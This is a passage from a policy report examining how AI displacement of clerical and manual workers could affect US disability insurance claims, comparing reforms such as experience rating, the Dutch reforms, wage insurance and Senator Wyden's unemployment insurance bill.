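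There is good evidence that information affects whether people apply for SSDI. *The Role of Information in Disability Insurance Application* (2018) studied the introduction of the Social Security statement, a personal summary that the government sent to workers. Among older people who had already reported a work limitation, the share applying in a two-year period roughly doubled, and previously uninformed people accounted for the increase. The effect on the older population as a whole was negligible.

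*Does Information Influence the Choice between Social Security Disability and Early Retirement* (Anand, Tran and Slavov, 2026) examines that choice directly. The question matters more now because workers receive less information by default. Empire Justice Center's *SSA Announces Its 2026 Regulatory Agenda* (2026) reports that the Social Security Administration plans to formally end the automatic mailing of statements, which it had already largely stopped. Workers can still request a statement or read it online. The change probably matters less for programmers than for people who rarely use computers, but workers have to know that the statement exists to look for it.

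A shortfall in Social Security's retirement trust fund could make SSDI more attractive relative to early retirement. According to AARP, Social Security's actuaries project that the trust fund for retirement and survivor benefits could run short as soon as late 2032, which would cut those benefits by nearly 20 percent unless Congress acts. Disability benefits have a separate trust fund, so if Congress allowed the cut and kept the funds separate, the gap between early retirement benefits and SSDI benefits would grow.

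Early retirement does not help a displaced worker of 52, and an ill worker of that age would have to rely on savings, relatives or SSDI. Early retirement is therefore a real alternative to SSDI for only some of the workers in the clerical scenario.

### Mental illness and long joblessness

Mental illness could be a more common route to SSDI for office workers than back pain. Someone with a bad back can often still do a desk job, while someone with severe depression may be unable to concentrate, meet deadlines or deal with colleagues. Losing a job can cause or worsen depression. Lerch found signs of this in places with more robots, though he could not establish the cause.

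The grid covers only physical strength, so an examiner has to judge a claim based on mental illness alone individually. The *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* is little help because it does not describe the mental and cognitive demands of jobs. These claims therefore leave more room for disagreement, and judges have approved fewer of them since being retrained. Depression that lifts within a year, for example because the person finds work, would not qualify.

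Lasting job losses would also raise disability applications, as they did in the coal counties of Appalachia. If AI permanently reduces demand for clerical work, a displaced 55-year-old clerk may have to learn a new occupation, and employers may be reluctant to train someone who is close to retirement and has health problems.

### The desk jobs that people with physical limits rely on

For people who can no longer lift or stand for long, a desk job is often the only alternative to disability benefits, but few desk jobs are open to people without qualifications. *The Physical Exertion Requirements of Unskilled Work* uses data from the Occupational Requirements Survey, in which the Bureau of Labor Statistics asks employers what their jobs involve. About 53 million Americans work in unskilled jobs, which a person can learn in a month or less. Only about one in ten of those jobs, or 5.6 million,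 are sedentary, and they make up 3.6 percent of all employment.

Many of those jobs are clerical. The bureau does not publish the number of unskilled sedentary jobs in each occupation, so the paper estimates it by multiplying the number of workers by the share in unskilled jobs and the share in sedentary ones. Of the 2.51 million general office clerks, 35.7 percent have unskilled jobs and 81.1 percent have sedentary ones. If the two are unrelated within the occupation, about 728,000 clerks have jobs that are both. Applying this method to each occupation and adding up the results gives 5.7 million unskilled sedentary jobs, very close to the official total. Applying it to the country as a whole gives 15.4 million, which is far too many because most unskilled work is physical.

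The shortage reflects a general pattern in which less physically demanding jobs require more qualifications. In RealClearMarkets' *There Are Very Few Easy Jobs in the United States* (2024), the economist David Weaver notes that food preparation and serving workers stand for 97 percent of the workday but generally need no minimum education, while legal workers stand for about 15 percent of it but nearly all need a minimum level of education. Weaver counts about 2.5 million unskilled sedentary jobs in just five occupations, and warns that AI could make some of today's easy jobs obsolete.

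If AI eliminated half the jobs in those five occupations, the national total of 5.6 million would fall by about 1.25 million, or 22 percent. Some of the workers who lost those jobs might have moved to a desk job after an injury and could not easily return to a warehouse or a kitchen. Injured people who had never worked in an office would also have fewer jobs to move into. AI could therefore increase disability claims from manual workers without replacing any manual jobs.

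### How lost desk jobs could change the "other work" test

If AI eliminates desk jobs, examiners should in principle find it harder to deny claims at step 5 on the ground that the applicant could do other work. The actual effect depends on how examiners reach that decision.

If an applicant matches a grid rule exactly, job losses do not immediately change the decision. The grid is based on the assumption that the economy has about 200 unskilled sedentary occupations, 1,600 if light work is included and 2,500 if medium work is too. These numbers come from data published in 1966. An examiner who applies the grid does not check whether the jobs still exist, so a 45-year-old limited to sedentary work would usually still be found "not disabled" after AI had replaced most clerks. Changing that result would require new regulations.

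The grid is only a guide when an applicant has mental limitations, trouble using the hands, or strength that falls between two categories. These cases are more common than exact matches. The examiner can generally deny such a claim by naming three occupations that the applicant could still do, unless the jobs exist only in small numbers in a few places. If AI eliminated one of the three, the examiner could name another.

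The loss of desk jobs would therefore matter most to people with several limitations, because there are already few jobs they can do. Suppose the claims processor can sit all day but can use her hands for only two hours. She already can't do most clerical work. If AI takes over the few jobs that involve mainly talking, such as answering routine calls, the examiner may be unable to name any occupation she can still do.

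The Social Security Administration revised its instructions for such cases on 28 October 2026. According to Newsroom America's *Social Security Updates Disability and Appeals Policy Instructions* (2026), the instructions explain how to decide whether a person's limitations reduce the range of available sedentary work slightly or significantly. The test still measures how much the person's health narrows the range of jobs, without accounting for how much technology has reduced the number of jobs in that range.

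At a hearing, a vocational expert can give evidence about how many jobs remain, but no fixed number counts as significant. Even if 1.25 million desk jobs were lost, about 4.3 million unskilled sedentary jobs would remain. A judge could reasonably find that enough for someone who can do most of them. A person with several limitations could do far fewer, and judges might disagree about whether that smaller number is significant.

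### Replacing the 1991 job list

The *Dictionary of Occupational Titles* makes it hard for examiners to account for these changes. Its entry for administrative clerks mentions typewriters and adding machines. The Labor Department last revised most entries in 1977.

An outdated job list can lead examiners to deny claims wrongly by naming jobs that have nearly disappeared. It can also lead to awards that a modern list would prevent, because it omits newer jobs that applicants could do. Government Executive's *Social Security occupational data update appears stalled after agency drops regulatory overhaul* (2025) reports that in June 2024 the Social Security Administration identified 114 occupations it would no longer use to deny claims, including telegraphers and film projectionists. The agency also required stronger evidence to deny claims based on another 13, including nut sorters and people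 who address envelopes by hand. It could add clerical occupations to these lists as AI replaces them, but a job can stay listed long after the work has gone, as addressing envelopes has.

The planned replacement would draw mainly on the Occupational Requirements Survey, which covers mental as well as physical demands. According to the Social Security Administration's *Occupational Information System (OIS) Project*, the agency still needs new regulations and a software tool that combines the survey with other data. The agency paused work on the tool in fiscal year 2021.

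The regulations stalled because the agency combined them with a more controversial change. ProPublica reported that a draft rule would have introduced modern job data and removed age almost entirely from disability decisions. Critics warned that hundreds of thousands of people could lose their benefits if age were removed. The administration dropped the entire rule in November 2025, and it is not on the regulatory agenda published in July 2026.

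Supporters of the draft rule argued that people with disabilities can now do new kinds of desk work, so age should matter less. AI weakens that argument if it reduces the number of desk jobs open to older people without specialist skills. Weaver (2025), in *Social Security Disability Needs New Data, Not New Policies*, argues that Congress should consider the case for better data separately from the case for removing age. He wants Congress to ask the agency which occupations examiners cite in denials, how often vocational experts use the new survey, and when the agency will stop using the old catalogue.

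Even the new data would be slow to show the effects of AI. The latest complete round of the survey ran from 2018 to 2023, so employers gave most of their answers before ChatGPT existed. The next round began around the start of 2024 and will take eight years, a length the agency chose to save money (an earlier estimate put the cost of a round at about $167 million). The agency relied on Bureau of Labor Statistics research showing that updates every five to ten years were enough, but that research dates from 2016, before generative AI began to change office work.

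The new system would reduce the delay in two ways. The bureau publishes preliminary results for some occupations each year, and a separate survey counts the workers in each occupation. A fall in the number of clerks would therefore show up sooner than a change in what clerks do. A bill in the previous Congress, the Improving Employment Options for DI Beneficiaries Act, would have required the agency to adopt the bureau's data within a year and update it every three years.

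The Congressional Research Service concludes that new data could increase, decrease or have no effect on the total number of awards, and the Social Security Administration has published no estimate. If AI displaces many clerical workers, current data would make awards more likely than data from 2018 to 2023 would, because the older data would still include jobs that AI has since replaced.

### AI tools that help people keep working

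AI may also reduce disability claims by making jobs easier. Speech recognition lets someone with arthritis dictate instead of typing. Automatic captions help deaf people follow meetings, and software that describes images helps blind people read charts. Someone who has trouble concentrating can use a language model to summarise a long document or turn it into a list of tasks. In Vu and Yin's study, people with difficulty seeing or hearing lost the most employment to robots, and they are also among the people these tools could help most.

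Researchers do not appear to have measured the effect of these tools on SSDI applications. Even a small effect would matter, because the programme receives so many applications from people whom AI has not displaced. If AI tools prevented 2 percent of applications, at the 2025 level of 1.93 million, there would be about 38,600 fewer a year. By comparison, a million displaced workers would file 16,000 to 54,000 applications in the broad scenario.

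The spread of personal computers offers some evidence of how older workers might respond to AI. Sanzenbacher cites one study that suggests people comfortable with computers had longer careers, and another that suggests pressure to learn to use them led some people to retire early. In a more recent survey, 18 percent of workers aged 50 to 64 used generative AI, much lower than the share among workers in their thirties and forties. Older workers, who are the most likely to qualify for SSDI, are therefore less likely to be using the tools that could keep them in work.

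Some tools also threaten the jobs they make accessible. Speech recognition helps a typist with sore hands, but it also lets her employer manage without typists. She may benefit if she can move to checking transcripts or dealing with clients, but may not if her whole job was typing.

A tool that helps someone keep working could count against a later disability claim. At step 4, the examiner considers the job as the applicant actually did it, including the equipment. If the claims processor had spent her last two years using dictation software to write her reports, an examiner could conclude that she can still do that job despite her arthritis. After a layoff, she would be less likely to get SSDI than a colleague with the same condition who had never used the software, even if no other employer offered her the same arrangement.

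## Proposals to redesign disability insurance

SSDI offers nothing to people with health problems while they are still doing substantial work, and they have to stop that work to apply. Since 2010, economists have proposed several ways to help them earlier, so that fewer people who could work end up on SSDI. Many of the proposals were made when enrolment was high and the programme's trust fund was running out, so they also aimed to save money. Several depend on an employer adapting a job, which is little help to someone whose job AI has replaced.

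### Private insurance before SSDI

In *Supporting Work*, Autor and Duggan (2010) proposed that all employers buy private disability insurance for their workers. Payments would start 90 days after a health problem stopped someone from doing their usual job and last up to two years. The insurer would pay for rehabilitation and workplace changes, and replace 60 percent of lost wages, up to $2,500 a month. Workers could apply for SSDI 21 months after the disability began, or immediately if they had one of the most severe conditions.

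This insurance would also top up part-time wages. Someone earning $2,000 a month who cut their hours by half would get $1,000 in wages and $600 from the insurer, for a total of $1,600. If they stopped working completely, they would get $1,200.

Autor and Duggan estimated a premium of $150 to $250 a year for each worker, and employers could pass on up to 40 percent of it to workers. They valued an average SSDI award, including Medicare, at $270,000, which is roughly the cost of insuring 1,000 workers for a year. They assumed that about 11 in every 1,000 insured workers would win SSDI each year, so the insurance would pay for itself if it kept one of those 11 in work. But the Social Security Administration counted 7.0 awards per 1,000 in 2010 and 4.1 in 2025. At the 2025 rate, the insurance would have to keep about one in four would-be recipients in work to pay for itself.

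Autor and Duggan cite workers' compensation, where premiums often depend on a firm's past claims, as evidence that employers respond to such costs. After inflation, spending on workers' compensation rose by only 3 percent between 1989 and 2009, while spending on SSDI recipients, including Medicare, more than tripled. A shift towards safer jobs probably explains part of the difference.

The plan would also cover workers for up to a year after they lose their jobs. Employers would fund this cover by paying double premiums during a worker's first year. Laid-off workers would receive the same share of their pay as UI replaces, but could not draw both benefits at once.

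If an insurer accepted the laid-off packer's claim, he would get about $1,500 a month from the end of his UI in August 2026 until April 2028, or $31,500 in total. Under the current system, he had no benefits in those 21 months. But he could not apply for SSDI until the end of October 2027. If his claim again took 25 months to succeed, he would have no benefits for about 19 months after the insurer's payments ended. The insurer could train him for lighter work in the meantime, but it could not adapt his old job because that job would be gone.

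The insurer Unum has promoted automatic enrollment in private disability insurance, which workers would pay for themselves unless they opted out. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Automatic Enrollment in Private Disability Insurance* argues that such policies would need minimum benefits and other protections to be good value for workers.

### Employer premiums that rise with claims

Richard Burkhauser and Mary Daly proposed in 2011 to change the SSDI payroll tax. Every employer currently pays the same rate. Under their plan, firms would pay a higher rate if their workers joined SSDI more often than average and a lower rate if they joined less often. States already use this approach, called experience rating, for UI. Burkhauser described the plan to a Senate committee in *SSDI Program Growth Will Continue Unless Fundamental Reforms Are Implemented* (2014).

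A hypothetical warehouse has 200 workers who each earn $36,000 a year, so its payroll is $7.2 million. The SSDI tax on that payroll is $129,600, half from the firm and half from the workers. The tax stays the same if another worker is awarded SSDI. Suppose that each award instead raised the firm's tax rate by 0.1 percentage points for three years. One award would cost the firm $7,200 a year, or $21,600 in total. The table shows how this would affect three decisions.

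| Decision | Change in the chance of an SSDI award | Expected change in the firm's tax |
|---|---|---|
| Buy a $5,000 lifting table for a packer with a bad back | Falls from 60% to 20% | −$8,640 |
| Hire a candidate with a bad back instead of a healthy one | Rises by 10 points | +$2,160 |
| Replace a packer with a machine | Rises from 0 to 35% | +$7,560 |

With a flat tax, all three amounts would be zero. Experience rating makes the lifting table worth buying, but it also gives the firm a reason to reject the candidate with a bad back. It probably would not stop the firm from replacing a worker with a machine, because doing so would save $36,000 a year in wages.

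Mann and Stapleton (2015), in *Increasing Employer Responsibility for Disability Benefits*, found that both this plan and Autor and Duggan's would place a fairly heavy burden on low-wage firms with fewer than 500 employees. The National Academy of Social Insurance's *Firm-Level Early Intervention* adds that the burden could be heavy for firms with many part-time or temporary workers. Autor and Duggan expected little effect on hiring, because their premium would be about a twentieth of the cost of health insurance. They would also base small firms' premiums on the record of their industry.

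The financial case for experience rating has weakened. Burkhauser told the Senate that SSDI would probably grow faster than officially projected unless Congress changed the programme. Instead, the number of disabled workers receiving SSDI has fallen from 8.8 million in 2012 to 6.99 million in July 2026.

### What the Dutch reforms achieved

Both employer plans draw on the Netherlands, where disability insurance had become a common way to shed unwanted workers. An employer who fired an older worker could owe three or four years' pay in severance, but until 1996 it paid nothing extra if the worker went onto disability benefits. *The Rise and Fall of Disability Insurance Enrollment in the Netherlands* (Koning and Lindeboom, 2015) cites an estimate that about a quarter of new recipients from 1993 to 2002 were really unemployed. It also cites research suggesting that the scheme made mass layoffs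 easier as the economy moved from industry to services.

The government made employers responsible for more of the cost and tightened the rules.

| Year | Reform | Estimated effect |
|---|---|---|
| 1996 | Employers pay sick workers' wages for a year | Fewer absences |
| 1998 | Premiums depend on a firm's past disability claims | 15 percent fewer new recipients at firms after an unexpected premium rise |
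| 2002 | Employers and sick workers must try to arrange a return to work (the Gatekeeper Protocol) | About 40 percent fewer awards, together with related measures |
| 2004 | Employers pay sick workers for two years | Not estimated separately |
| 2006 | Benefits require a 35 percent loss of earning capacity, up from 15 percent | About a quarter fewer awards |

The share of insured workers on disability benefits fell from 11 percent in 2001 to 7.2 percent in 2012. Over the same period, annual new awards fell from 1.5 to 0.5 percent of insured workers.

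Under the Dutch Gatekeeper Protocol, the employer and worker must assess the illness within six weeks and write a return-to-work plan within eight. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities' *Disability Insurance in the Netherlands* explains that an employer with no suitable job must pay an agency to look for one elsewhere. Employers who neglect these duties may have to keep paying the worker for up to another year.

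The reforms probably made employers more cautious about hiring people in poor health. A firm could owe two years of sick pay and ten years of disability benefits for one permanent employee, but it did not individually bear these costs for temporary staff. The share of disability awards going to workers without permanent contracts rose from 42 percent in 2007 to 55 percent in 2011, much faster than their share of the workforce. Koning and Lindeboom think people in poor health increasingly ended up in temporary jobs, but note that no study has shown that experience rating was the cause. Parliament later voted to make employers responsible for temporary workers too, from 2016.

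The evidence on employment is mixed. After 2002, the employment gap between men in good and poor health narrowed by about 5 percentage points, but the gap among women barely changed. More people in poor health had neither a job nor disability benefits. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities reports that about half of disabled people had jobs in 2000, while only a third worked at least 12 hours a week in 2014. A recession between those years may explain part of that fall.

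*Does Stricter Disability Screening Lead to Improved Targeting* (Campana, Koning and Lindeboom, 2026) compared people who applied just before and just after the protocol took effect, and followed them for up to 18 years. The protocol reduced applications by 33 percent. In the first year, the people it deterred survived at similar rates to workers who had never applied. From the second year, their survival and employment looked more like those of people who applied and were denied. Many had mental health or muscle and joint problems, which are rarely fatal but can make it hard to keep a job. The protocol therefore seems to have deterred many people who had real difficulty working.

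The rate of new disability awards has less room to fall in the United States than it had in the Netherlands. New SSDI awards went to 0.41 percent of insured workers in 2025, which is below the Dutch rate in 2012. Unlike Dutch employers, American employers also have no general duty to pay sick workers for two years.

The employer's duty to look for a job at another firm for a worker on sick leave could help when the old job has disappeared, as long as the worker is still employed. A clerk whose employer replaces her with AI before she goes on sick leave would have no employer to look for her.

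### Helping people before they join SSDI

Efforts to help SSDI recipients return to work have had little success. *What Factors Explain the Drop in Disability Insurance Rolls* (Liu and Quinby, 2023) notes that less than 1 percent of recipients left SSDI for work in 2019. Under the Ticket to Work programme, which Congress authorised in 1999, recipients can try working for up to nine months without losing benefits and can keep Medicare for years afterwards. The government issued 12.2 million tickets in the programme's first seven years, and fewer than 1,400 led to a successful return to work.

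Another approach, a benefit offset, would let recipients keep part of their benefit as they earn more. Recipients who earn more than the limit can now eventually lose their whole benefit. With an offset, they would lose $1 in benefits for every $2 they earned above a threshold. A clerk who receives a $1,679 monthly benefit and earns $1,000 a month above the threshold would keep $1,179 of her benefit.

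In the 2010s, the Social Security Administration ran a large randomised trial, the Benefit Offset National Demonstration, which let disability insurance recipients keep more of their benefits when they worked. It found no clear increase in average earnings. The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities had expected little from new trials because few recipients are able to work, as it argued in *Demonstrations to Promote Work Among Disability Beneficiaries Likely to Produce Limited Results*. By contrast, a Norwegian study by Kostøl and Mogstad (2014) found that financial incentives increased recipients' employment and earnings, according to the review *Poverty alleviation policies, programs and practices for people with disabilities*.

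Jeffrey Liebman and Jack Smalligan therefore wanted to reach people earlier. In a policy paper for the Hamilton Project (2013), they proposed three trials:

- **Help for applicants:** People who seemed likely to qualify for SSDI but able to do some work would suspend their applications. In return, the government would offer health care, job support, a wage subsidy and perhaps a few months of cash.
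- **Help through the states:** States would combine federal and state money for health care, rehabilitation and welfare to help people at risk of needing disability benefits. They would earn a bonus if fewer people joined SSDI and SSI.
- **A tax credit for employers:** Firms that volunteered would receive three-quarters of the annual savings if they reduced their workers' SSDI enrolment by at least 20 percent. The count would include people who had since left the firm.

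The federal government would bear most of the cost. Liebman and Smalligan assumed that a third of SSDI recipients might be suitable for early help and that a third of those would then work instead. That would reduce the number of recipients by a ninth and save about 0.1 percent of GDP a year. They wanted trials because the evidence was too weak to show which reforms would work.

They warned that the employer credit could encourage illegal discrimination in hiring. A trial limited to current employees would avoid this but would reveal less about how serious the problem was.

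In a paper for the Committee for a Responsible Federal Budget, Stapleton, Ben-Shalom and Mann propose early support for people who miss at least five months of work because of a serious medical condition. They would fund it from existing programmes and private insurance, and they reject new charges on employers because these could discourage hiring. Eight states received Labor Department grants to develop related systems, which could provide evidence before any national expansion.

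The trial for applicants would probably help the most of Liebman and Smalligan's three after a job disappears, because a worker could take the wage subsidy to a new employer. Suppose the clerk can find only a job that pays $2,000 a month. That is $321 more than her SSDI benefit, and a 20 percent subsidy would raise the difference to $721. The subsidy would not help her if she could not find a job.

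### Partial and temporary benefits

SSDI treats applicants as either able or unable to do substantial work. The Mercatus Center's *Saving Social Security Disability Insurance* sets out a proposal by Jason Fichtner and Jason Seligman to cover partial and temporary disabilities as well.

Nicole Maestas's 2019 plan would replace the grid with a measurement of each applicant's abilities. According to Harvard Medical School's *Reforms Could Modernize SSDI*, examiners would compare those abilities with the demands of jobs for which the applicant is qualified. People who could do some work would get a partial benefit on top of their wages, and people who could do none would get the full benefit. Applicants would no longer have to stop working to apply.

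The Dutch system shows what such a test might involve. *Inability to Work Fulltime and the Association with Paid Employment* describes how doctors score 106 items, including concentration, handling conflict, use of the hands and how many hours a person can work. The benefits agency then estimates how much the person could earn in suitable jobs. An American version would need current information on jobs, but the Social Security Administration has not fully replaced its 1991 catalogue of occupations.

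Payroll taxes would presumably still pay for the benefits. The total cost could rise, because some people who now get nothing would qualify for a partial benefit. It could also fall if people with a partial benefit kept working instead of claiming a full one.

Partial benefits work much better when suitable jobs exist. Suppose the clerk, who used to earn $2,917 a month, could still earn $1,750, and the programme replaced 70 percent of the difference, as the Dutch one does at first. Her benefit would be $817. If she found a job at $1,750, she would have $2,567 in total, far more than SSDI would pay. If AI had taken those jobs and she found no work, she would have only the $817, less than half her full SSDI benefit. Dutch assessors no longer consider whether the particular jobs a claimant could do are available, so an American programme that copied this rule could leave displaced workers with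 very little.

Temporary disability benefits suit someone who will recover and return to a job, but a displaced worker may have no job to return to. In the Netherlands, only 14 percent of people who started receiving temporary benefits between 2006 and 2010 had left them by the time researchers checked, and some of those had retired or moved to permanent benefits. Of the recipients who might recover, the Dutch benefits agency places only 10 to 15 percent in a programme to help them return to work.

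### The case for protecting access

Stricter rules could also exclude people for whom SSDI is especially valuable. In *Beyond Health* (2022), Manasi Deshpande and Lee Lockwood found that recipients with less severe health conditions were much more likely than non-recipients to have suffered other setbacks, such as losing a job, and were by many measures worse off than recipients with more severe conditions.

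Deshpande and Lockwood estimated that disability benefits are worth more than a tax cut of the same cost, after accounting for the work that benefits discourage. The difference was $7,700 a year for each recipient with a less severe condition and $9,900 for each with a more severe one. About half of the programmes' value came from insuring people against risks other than bad health. These amounts depend on assumptions about how much people value extra income when they are poor, but they suggest that removing people with less severe conditions could do more harm than good.

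Many people also struggle to get benefits they may be entitled to. Autor and Duggan reported that judges overturned about 75 percent of the denials that reached them, and that almost 40 percent of awards came on appeal. Some of those applicants had become sicker or found better evidence since the first decision, so not every reversal means the examiner made a mistake. But outcomes also depended on the judge. About a quarter of judges approved fewer than 55 percent of cases, while a third approved more than 75 percent.

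Wrong denials are harmful because few borderline applicants return to steady work after a judge turns them down, as Hoynes and colleagues found. Liebman and Smalligan wanted Congress to guarantee funding for the state agencies that decide claims, so that examiners could gather better evidence at the start. That could reduce both wrong denials and wrong awards.

Liu and Quinby suggest that, now that SSDI's finances are stronger, the programme could put more weight on protecting vulnerable people and less on encouraging work. For workers displaced by AI, this supports voluntary help and wage subsidies more than stricter screening. But SSDI protects against job loss only for people who are also in poor health, so even a more generous version would not help most displaced workers.

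## Proposals to insure displaced workers directly

Another approach is to pay people who lose their jobs, whether or not they are ill. From 1962 to 2022, the United States did this for some workers displaced by imports. Several current proposals would do the same for workers displaced by AI, or improve unemployment insurance (UI) for everyone. A displaced worker with a health problem might then have less reason to apply for SSDI, though the evidence for this is limited.

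### Sixty years of Trade Adjustment Assistance

Congress created Trade Adjustment Assistance in 1962 alongside tariff cuts. Workers had to show that imports resulting from trade agreements were the major cause of their job loss. Those who did could receive up to 75 percent of their old pay, including unemployment insurance, for a year, and for another 26 weeks if they were in training.

Leibenluft (2026), in *Lessons from past trade adjustment policies to support displaced workers*, recounts that officials approved none of the 26 applications for trade adjustment assistance filed in the program's first six years. Congress loosened the eligibility test in 1974, and 1.3 million workers qualified between 1975 and 1981. The Reagan administration was stricter, and the approval rate fell from 81 percent in 1980 to below 15 percent in the next two years.

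A 2009 law opened Trade Adjustment Assistance to service workers and offered up to two and a half years of payments to workers in training. About 280,000 workers qualified in fiscal year 2010. Congress let the programme lapse in 2022, and it now serves only people approved before then. Representative Linda Sánchez's *Trade Adjustment Assistance Modernization Act* (2026) would restore it.

The programme did not reach most of the workers it was meant for. Chinese imports may have eliminated as many as 2 million jobs in the early to mid-2000s, but the programme covered only about 130,000 workers a year between 2004 and 2006, and fewer than 50,000 a year started training. This low coverage helps explain why the programme's payments rose far less than SSDI payments in places exposed to those imports.

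### What happened to the workers it reached

The two best-known evaluations differ on whether the programme was worth its cost. In 2012 the research company Mathematica compared participants with other unemployed workers. After four years participants had almost caught up in employment and earnings, but had not made up for the income they lost while training. Mathematica put the net cost to society at $53,802 per participant, excluding any gains from freer trade.

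Participants may have differed from other unemployed workers in ways that Mathematica could not observe. Benjamin Hyman's 2018 study addressed this problem by using differences in how readily government investigators approved applications, as other economists have done with disability examiners. Some investigators approved far more applications from the same industry than others did. Hyman found that retrained workers earned about $50,000 more over ten years, after giving up roughly $10,000 in income while they trained. They were also more likely to change industry and move to places with better jobs.

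The estimates differ partly because Hyman followed workers for longer, and training has an immediate cost and a delayed return. Mathematica's four-year follow-up also overlapped with the Great Recession. Hyman's estimate is more convincing, but it matters less for workers close to retirement. The laid-off packer, at 56, would have 11 years before full retirement age to recover the cost of training, while a 62-year-old would have five. The gains also faded over time in states where training was short.

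The results that Leibenluft reports cover employment and earnings, not disability claims. Better earnings should make SSDI less attractive, but that is a presumption.

### Wage insurance

Wage insurance temporarily covers part of the pay cut when a displaced worker takes a lower-paid job. The 2009 law included a version for workers over 50 that paid up to $10,000.

If the clerk who used to earn $2,917 a month can now find only a job at $2,000, wage insurance that pays half of the $917 difference would give her $458 a month, for a total of $2,458. That is $779 a month more than she would get from SSDI, compared with $321 more without wage insurance. She would reach the $10,000 limit after nearly 22 months.

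The insurance also changes when she does better by applying for SSDI. If she has a 50 percent chance of winning benefits, and only monthly income counts, she does better by applying when her chance of finding the job is below 42 percent without the insurance, or below 34 percent with it. This comparison overstates the insurance's effect, because SSDI could pay her until she retires and the insurance lasts less than two years.

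A benefit capped at $10,000 would do much less for a programmer whose pay drops from $120,000 to $50,000 a year. Half of the lost pay is $2,917 a month, so the benefit would run out in under four months.

Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive estimated the effect of the programme's wage insurance by comparing workers just above and just below the age cutoff of 50. According to Leibenluft, they found that it raised the probability of having a job by 8 to 17 percent in the two years after displacement, and the effect then faded to zero. Total earnings over four years rose by $18,000. The government gained more in revenue than it spent, even before counting any savings on disability insurance.

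Those disability savings are plausible, because wage insurance helped people around the age at which the vocational rules become more favourable. But nobody appears to have measured them. The same comparison of claims by workers just under and just over 50 would not isolate the effect of wage insurance, because the SSDI rules also change at 50. Researchers would also need to compare workers of the same ages who had no wage insurance.

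Wage insurance may suit technological change particularly well, because much of the damage to workers is lower pay. In *Technological Change and the Consequences of Job Loss* (2023), J. Carter Braxton and Bledi Taska used the skills listed in online job advertisements to measure how much each occupation had changed. They attributed 45 percent of the fall in earnings after job loss to technological change. Workers who lacked the new skills moved to lower-paying occupations that still used their old ones.

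The *AI Disruption Plan* from the think tank Third Way proposes federal wage insurance for mid- and late-career workers. Like the wage subsidy that Liebman and Smalligan proposed for SSDI applicants, the insurance would not help anyone who could not find a job.

### Senator Wyden's bill

The most detailed current proposal is Senator Ron Wyden's *Stability and Opportunity for Workers Act* (2026), which he released as a draft in October. It would require every state to pay UI for at least 26 weeks and to replace at least 75 percent of a worker's pay, up to a cap no lower than two-thirds of the state's average weekly wage. States would have until January 2028 to comply.

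The table applies these rules to a hypothetical state that now replaces half of pay up to $600 a week. The average wage there is $1,200 a week, so the new cap would be $800.

| | UI per week now | UI per week under the bill | UI per month under the bill | SSDI per month |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Packer | $346 | $519 | $2,249 | $1,641 |
| Clerk | $336 | $504 | $2,184 | $1,679 |
| Programmer | $600 | $800 | $3,467 | $3,563 |

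The packer and the clerk would receive far more each month from UI than from SSDI, but usually for only six months. In Arkansas, where UI now stops after 12 weeks, the packer's total would rise from $4,152 to about $13,500.

Some of the bill's provisions would help people in poor health. States could not deny UI to people for seeking only part-time work, as long as they seek at least 20 hours a week or half their usual hours. Recipients could also earn up to a third of their weekly benefit without losing any of it. The packer could therefore look for 20 hours of light work and keep his full benefit while earning $173 a week. People who were too ill to work during the period that normally determines eligibility could count earlier earnings instead.

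The bill would also create a programme called Transition Wages to support workers displaced by AI while they retrain, and a jobseeker's allowance for people outside the normal system, such as gig workers (Senate Finance Committee, *Amid AI Boom, Wyden Unveils Proposals to Ensure Wage Security*, 2026). News reports differ on how long Transition Wages would last. *Unemployment benefits would get boost under new bill linked to AI fears* (Blake, 2026) gives up to 26 extra weeks but also cites a report of up to two years.

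An earlier version of the bill, described by the Office of Senator Bennet, set the jobseeker's allowance at $250 a week, or about $1,083 a month. That is slightly more than the maximum SSI payment, and it would not require a medical decision. Someone with little work history and a health problem could use the allowance in place of SSI for a time, although SSI usually comes with Medicaid.

Blake reports that UI benefits would last longer in a downturn and could run for 52 weeks when unemployment reaches 8.5 percent. Average unemployment was above that level from 2009 to 2011, but AI could displace many people without pushing it that high. The unemployment rate may hardly move if employers cut jobs gradually or if displaced workers stop looking for work. Third Way would instead extend support when layoffs spike, which would help workers after sudden cuts but not during a long slowdown in hiring.

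Wyden would impose a new tax on data centre operators to raise money for worker assistance. He also wants to end several of their tax breaks. His announcement includes no estimate of the benefits' cost or the tax's revenue. Blake thought the bill was unlikely to get through the Republican-controlled Finance Committee.

### Insurance against AI displacement

*We Need a New Kind of Insurance for AI Job Loss* (2025), a guest commentary in AI Frontiers, proposes a separate programme for people who lose their jobs to AI. All employees and freelancers would have to take part. Benefits would depend on a person's previous earnings, chance of finding work and need for retraining. Companies that use more AI would pay higher contributions, and recipients who later earned more than $400,000 a year would repay some of their benefits.

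The proposal does not set benefit amounts, a time limit or a test for whether AI caused a job loss. It also bases firms' contributions on their AI use, as a proxy for displacement, so a hospital that gives every nurse an AI assistant and lays off no one could pay more than a call centre that uses a little AI to replace half its staff. The commentary acknowledges that high contributions could discourage firms, especially small ones, from adopting useful technology.

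### Proving that AI caused a layoff

Often no one can say which workers lost their jobs because of AI. For example, an insurance company with 100 claims processors might adopt new software that allows 70 people to do the same work. If the company also loses a fifth of its business that year, it will need only 56 processors and lay off 44.

Of the 44 layoffs, the loss of business alone would have caused 20, which leaves 24 for the software. But the software alone would have caused 30. AI therefore accounts for between 24 and 30 of the layoffs, and no record could show which workers those were. The company may also have lost its customers to a rival that used AI to cut prices.

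Employers' explanations for layoffs are not reliable evidence of whether AI caused them. Equitable Growth's *Why Unemployment Insurance Alone Is Not Enough in the AI Era* points out that employers name AI as the reason for layoffs whether or not there is evidence for it. Blaming new technology may sound better to investors than admitting to weak sales. If employers had to pay more for each worker displaced by AI, they would have a reason to blame something else.

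Tying benefits to the reason someone is out of work can create a lot of trouble, as the pandemic showed. A temporary federal programme paid people who were ineligible for normal UI and out of work because of COVID-19. Several states asked for the reason only when people first applied. Evermore (2026), in *AI is New. The Challenge of Mass Unemployment Isn't*, describes how the Labor Department later told those states they needed a reason for every week. The states had to contact everyone who had received the benefit that year, and they treated people who did not reply as overpaid, even if those people had never received the request.

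Senator Mark Warner's *National Workforce Transition Fund Act* (2026) would base eligibility on labour market indicators, so workers would not have to prove individually that AI caused their layoffs. If clerical employment in an area fell sharply, for example, all clerks who lost their jobs there might qualify. This would be faster than investigating each layoff, but it would include some people displaced for other reasons and exclude a clerk who lost her job to AI in an area where employment was stable.

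### Benefits that ignore the cause
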